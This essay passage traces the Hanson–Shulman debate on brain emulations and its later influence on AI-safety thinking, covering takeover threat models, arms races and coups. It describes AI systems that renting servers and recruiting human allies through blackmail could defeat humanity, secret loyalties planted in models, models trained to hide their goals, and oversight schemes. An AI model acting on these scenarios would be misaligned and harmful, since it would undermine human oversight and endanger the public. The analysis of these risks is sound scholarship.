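Shulman asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret, "Stalinesque" government project with a six-month lead would use these methods to establish a singleton. Hanson thought a lead of up to about a year was possible, but he gave no probability in the printed comments. He said that Shulman seemed to have a detailed model of how a world dictatorship arises and would have to convince people of it. Shulman replied that he did have a model, which covered the politics of em societies and the logistics of taking over, but that a thorough discussion would need several posts. The book contains no such posts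 by him, and neither he nor Hanson settled the probability.

### Does expecting a war help to cause one?

James Miller thought a struggle for control might begin before anyone had a useful em. In "Billion Dollar Bots", published on the same day as Shulman's first post, he argued that the first em would be so slow and expensive that people would see cheap ones coming years ahead. Governments would then spend trillions of dollars on em projects. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone slow down and make sure the ems were friendly, but each would gain by taking huge risks whatever the other did, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Miller hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China would not compete and the US military could go slowly, but he doubted this would happen, given China's growth.

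Miller's scenario makes a race more likely and a surprise victory less likely, since years of warning would give rivals time to start their own projects. Hanson objected that there need not be a race, and a week later he explained why in "Total Tech Wars".

Hanson wrote that any new technology helps some people more than others, so people can always describe it as a conflict, and any conflict as a total war. A group that believes its opponents want complete victory, and that one side's gain is always the other's loss, will refuse to cooperate and put everything into winning. Others who see this may have to do the same. In Hanson's view a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists", so careless talk about one could help start it. He wanted em firms to seek profits and come to depend on one another, and he asked anyone who thought ems would lead to war to explain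 why ems differed from other important technologies.

Hanson wrote that if scanning and brain modelling are ready long before computers are cheap, ems will replace workers gradually as computer prices fall. But if the last modelling breakthrough comes when computers are already cheap enough to run ems for far less than human wages, one group could suddenly gain enormous wealth. He accepted that such a group might turn its breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage if it believed it was in a total war. Shulman's scenario requires something close to this second case, because enough hardware to run millions of ems must already be available when his project succeeds. Neither Shulman nor Hanson gave a reason to expect modelling to arrive after cheap computers or before them.

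Yudkowsky disliked "total tech war" and preferred "winner take all". He meant that the technology gives someone the option of taking over, whether or not they use it. He distinguished three technological landscapes. If the landscape is smooth, nobody can dominate even when developers keep their discoveries to themselves. If it is fairly steep, a developer who shares nothing can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. If it has cliffs, one developer may get the chance to take over even when everyone has been sharing. Yudkowsky thought expectations could be self-fulfilling only on the fairly steep landscape. He thought nanotechnology had that kind of landscape, while AI had one with cliffs.

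Hanson did not say where ems belonged, but Shulman's argument fits the steep landscape best. The project he describes pulls ahead because only it knows how to run ems cheaply. If it shared the design, other countries could copy their own engineers and run the copies on their own server farms. Hanson's warning applies most strongly here, because fear of a takeover gives each country a reason to keep its design secret, and that secrecy makes a takeover possible.

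Shulman wrote under "Emulations Go Foom" that the choices in an unstable arms race of this kind were to trust the motives of the leading developer or to coordinate through measures such as treaties backed by inspection. He preferred to coordinate. Hanson replied that the technology was no more likely to produce an arms race than most others that cut costs, and so did not discuss how a treaty might work. Inspectors would have to find out what was running in another country's server farms without learning its military secrets. In 2010 Shulman proposed joint inspection teams of ems from each side. Their governments would regularly reset the ems to saved versions so that they did not retain any secrets.

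## What did later thinking about AI take from the argument?

Hanson guessed in 2008 that brain emulation would arrive in two to six decades, before other kinds of machine intelligence. The earliest date in that range is 2028, but other kinds of AI have already advanced further than emulation.

Emulation research is still at the stage of small animals. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped the roughly 139,000 neurons of a fruit fly and the connections between them. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues used that wiring to build a simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons a fly uses when it tastes sugar and starts to feed. However, they gave every neuron the same simple behaviour, and a wiring diagram does not show how connections change as an animal learns. A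 human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Meanwhile, AI systems write software, prove theorems and carry out research projects, so Shulman's argument now matters mainly if it still holds with AI in place of ems.

### Which steps survive without ems?

Copying works at least as well for AI models as for ems. A trained model is a set of files, and training it takes far more computing power than running one copy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The private firm in Shulman's scenario had to sell anonymous novels or court billionaires to get server farms, but an AI company would already have the hardware it used for training. Amodei adds that slow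 responses from the physical world may limit what the copies can do with their speed, and the same would be true of fast ems.

A faithful copy of an engineer could do all of the engineer's thinking on its first day, but AI systems became good at some research tasks long before others. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) therefore measures the speed of a takeoff by the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. That interval would be close to zero for ems but could last years for AI, giving rivals time to catch up and governments time to notice, much as Hanson expected.

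Builders of ems would not need to understand how a brain produces thought, and AI developers turned out to be in a similar position. They train large networks on data and don't write the rules that the networks follow. But they design the training process, and they can change it and run it again on more hardware. An AI project can therefore make the AIs that do its research smarter, while the researchers in Shulman's growth model only become more numerous.

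The largest change concerns values. An AI project has to worry about who will win, as the project in Shulman's 2008 argument did, and also about whether the AI systems doing its research share its goals. An em starts with the character of a person whom the project may have known for years. In *AGI and lock in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) call emulation a straightforward way to build a machine that shares its creators' goals, though each copy might pursue its own happiness and its values might drift. They expect AI to come first, and think its designers could ultimately control its goals more closely than an em's. But they accept that this may be very difficult, and that AI systems might end up ruling the world if it fails.

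### From ems to arms races

Shulman extended the argument to AI within about a year. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), he considered programs at least as capable as skilled humans, whether designed from scratch or copied from brains. Some writers wanted regulation to slow such work, and others replied that competition between countries would defeat the regulation, as it had often defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

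Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (2011) supplied a step missing from Shulman's 2008 comments, which never explained how ems would disarm countries with nuclear missiles. A country with slightly better drones gains little, because its rivals can still deter it with older weapons. But if the leading country starts an intelligence explosion a few months before anyone else, its rivals may fall many generations of technology behind, and it is then much more likely to be able to disarm them safely than if it were only one generation ahead.

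This argument is better than the one from 2008, though it still relies on the leader turning research into working weapons within those months. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed. The extra thinkers would have to improve the technology and then get it built.

Shulman and Armstrong noted that the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so countries have held leads of several years despite espionage. They also thought an AI treaty would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials and large plants, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to ignore any punishment. Today's frontier models need very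 large data centres, which should make AI projects easier to detect than the ones Shulman and Armstrong had in mind.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that can build AI sooner by taking fewer safety precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the risk of disaster. Better information about each team's progress can also raise it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. This complicates Hanson's hopes for leaks, since news of a rival's progress can narrow the rival's lead and make the race more dangerous.

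### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman also argued in his 2010 paper on superorganisms that they would have an economic advantage over other ems. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems who will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Suppose a firm saves an em's state when it is rested and concentrating well. For each short task, the firm starts a copy from that saved state, lets it finish, deletes it and gives the hardware to a fresh copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour or so. Most people would object to being the deleted copy, but members of a superorganism would agree to it. In a market where wages barely cover the rent on hardware, they could outbid ems who cared about their own survival, and would soon make up most of the population.

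He didn't think such ems would need strange minds. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Ems who rejected that view might still accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, especially if another copy could continue their life. The survey question is an imperfect guide because it involves a person with only one successor, and an em facing deletion may have had experiences that no other copy shares.

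Shulman gives the example of a war in which a first strike would completely destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Nuclear deterrence might not restrain a superorganism in this position, because it could replace its losses by running more copies, while ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. The example makes recovery look too easy. Retaliation would kill ems by destroying data centres, power stations and chip factories, and saved copies can't run until someone rebuilds those.

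Replying in 2011 on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that shared values take a lot of resources to maintain and that groups can coordinate well without them. He said that organisms and firms achieve far more internal loyalty than species and nations do, and that ems could get most of the gains Shulman described through property, contracts and trade. He thought Shulman had shown at most that em organisations would be somewhat larger than human ones, not that anything would push them to a global scale. Shulman had argued in the paper that competition between countries would provide that push, because if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon outgrow those that banned them.

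Shulman applied the same reasoning in a January 2010 seminar in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The productive part of the scheme is now ordinary practice. AI companies start many copies from the same saved model, give each a task and discard its working state afterwards. They don't need to persuade the copies to accept this by appealing to a philosophy of personal identity.

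### Does a late breakthrough make a sharper takeoff?

Hanson had noted in the debate that ems would arrive gradually if computers were the last missing piece, and suddenly if brain modelling was. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) developed the corresponding argument for AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, starting from the common forecast that cheap hardware as powerful as a brain would lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades.

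Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains what follows if the forecast is wrong. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, leaving little for extra copies. Growth will at first depend on how fast they can get more hardware. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers wait for the right ideas. Once they have those ideas, they can run many copies at once, and the explosion may be very sudden. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. He added that this hardware surplus, or "hardware overhang", could also build up before the first brain emulation.

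AI developers have relied on training runs near the limit of what they can afford. This resembles Sandberg's gentler case, except that he assumed running the first AI would take most of a project's hardware and leave little for copies. With present methods, training uses most of the hardware, and the finished model needs only a small part. A project can therefore run millions of copies as soon as training ends, even if AI arrives early. It can run fewer if each copy needs a great deal of computing power to think well.

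### Documented debts and resemblances

Yudkowsky continued his debate with Hanson in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which the book of the debate reprints. He asked how much a mind would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether each improvement would be enough to produce the next. This is close to the question behind Shulman's equation, but Yudkowsky was mainly interested in researchers who become more able, and he took the evolution of human brains as evidence that modest changes in a brain can bring large gains.

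Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument about control its standard vocabulary. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for a project to achieve "complete world domination". A project can have this advantage and decline to use it. Bostrom also compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. Two projects are unlikely to go through the takeoff together if it lasts days, but several probably will if it lasts years. Shulman's influence on the book is well documented, since it cites his superorganism paper and the two men had already written about arms races together.

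In the acknowledgements of the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thanks Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas", but doesn't connect them to the 2008 post.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the argument from numbers its best-known form in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run several hundred million copies for a year, over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel. Karnofsky argued that AI systems with only human ability could defeat humanity if they worked together.

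Some of Karnofsky's details closely resemble those of the secret project Shulman described in 2008. Karnofsky's AIs earn money online and rent servers through human allies, whom they recruit with promises, threats or blackmail. He thanks Shulman and quotes his phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", which describes a world where anyone with enough computing power could run a large AI population. But he does not cite the 2008 post or the papers on ems, and he takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He more likely got the shared details from talking with Shulman than from the post.

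Shulman made the argument again himself in two 2023 interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, with AI systems rather than brain emulations as the researchers.

The argument about loyalty is easier to trace in later work. *AGI and lock in*, which Shulman co-wrote, cites both his superorganism paper and Hanson's reply. It also answers Hanson's complaint that a project loses what its researchers learn if it keeps resetting them. It describes a scheme in which some copies spend a long time on a problem, while others that have changed much less since their last test must approve every new insight or design. The project can then keep the discoveries without having to trust the copies that made them. This only works if the approving copies can judge work that they have not had time to follow in full.

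In 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar applied similar reasoning in *AI-Enabled Coups* to a leader who wants to seize a single country. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers who will obey them, and AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. Davidson and his coauthors estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion AI copies with roughly human ability. Their paper is linked to Shulman's work on ems only indirectly, through *AGI and lock in*, which they cite.

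Davidson and colleagues add a danger that Shulman's hand-picked loyalists did not pose. A chief executive could have AI researchers build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones until armies and governments were using them. Researchers have already trained AI models to hide their goals until they can act on them, although Davidson and colleagues say such deception is still basic and easy to discover. Among other remedies, they propose that militaries buy AI from several suppliers, much as Hanson expected firms to avoid relying on one clan of ems.

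### What could copied researchers do?

Shulman's least familiar assumption in 2008 was that a project could put thousands of machine researchers to work at once. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the copies one company could run in 2030 would equal between 5 million and 50 billion human workers, since AI systems can work around the clock. This assumes that AI uses computing power as efficiently as a brain does. For comparison, research and development worldwide employs the equivalent of about 20 million full-time people.

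How much so many copies could achieve depends partly on whether they can tell when they have succeeded. It is harder to check whether a researcher chose the right problem than to check a proof, which a computer can do. That difficulty matters less for the task Shulman gave his ems, because a project can measure how much an em costs to run and check whether it still thinks properly. It matters more for AI, where progress also depends on deciding which expensive experiments to run.

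Shulman's case is therefore stronger on copied labour than on runaway improvement. His feedback loop depends on how much faster AI itself would improve because of the copies' work, which cannot be determined by counting the copies.

### How can anyone measure a lead?

The gap between published AI models is the easiest lead to measure. If the best score on a benchmark rises by 12 points a year and a rival's newest model is three points behind, the rival trails by about three months, much less than the lead of about a year that Hanson had allowed.

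But the gap between released models is an imperfect measure of lead time. Companies choose when to release a model, and the leading ones keep stronger models private. The project Shulman describes would not sell its best ems, so comparing products would not reveal its lead. Rivals can also learn from a public model by studying its answers, which they could no longer do if the leader stopped releasing models. Benchmark scores also leave out hardware. If two companies have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that company has a large advantage.

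A short lead could also matter more after full automation. If automation made the leader's research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the present pace. Shulman and Armstrong make this argument about generations of technology, and small gaps before full automation can't refute it.

### Hanson's later views

Hanson has kept to his main position. Reviewing *Superintelligence* in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), he agreed that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people. But he found it hard to accept a local explosion, in which one small project improves faster than the rest of the world put together. He saw no reason to expect one project to find a general method of improvement that everyone else had missed.

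The spread of AI across many companies fits Hanson's view well, but his record on timing is worse. In *The Age of Em* he reported an informal survey of AI experts about progress in their own fields, and inferred that AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates. That was part of his reason for expecting brain emulations first.

Hanson returned to the subject in *AI Risk, Again* (2023), after the success of ChatGPT. He still thought a sudden takeover required too many unlikely things to happen together. An AI would have to find an unusually powerful way to improve itself, go far beyond its rivals before its owners noticed, and develop goals very different from theirs. These doubts are reasonable for an AI that escapes its makers, but they have less force against Shulman's project, because its owners know what their copies are doing and have told them to do it.
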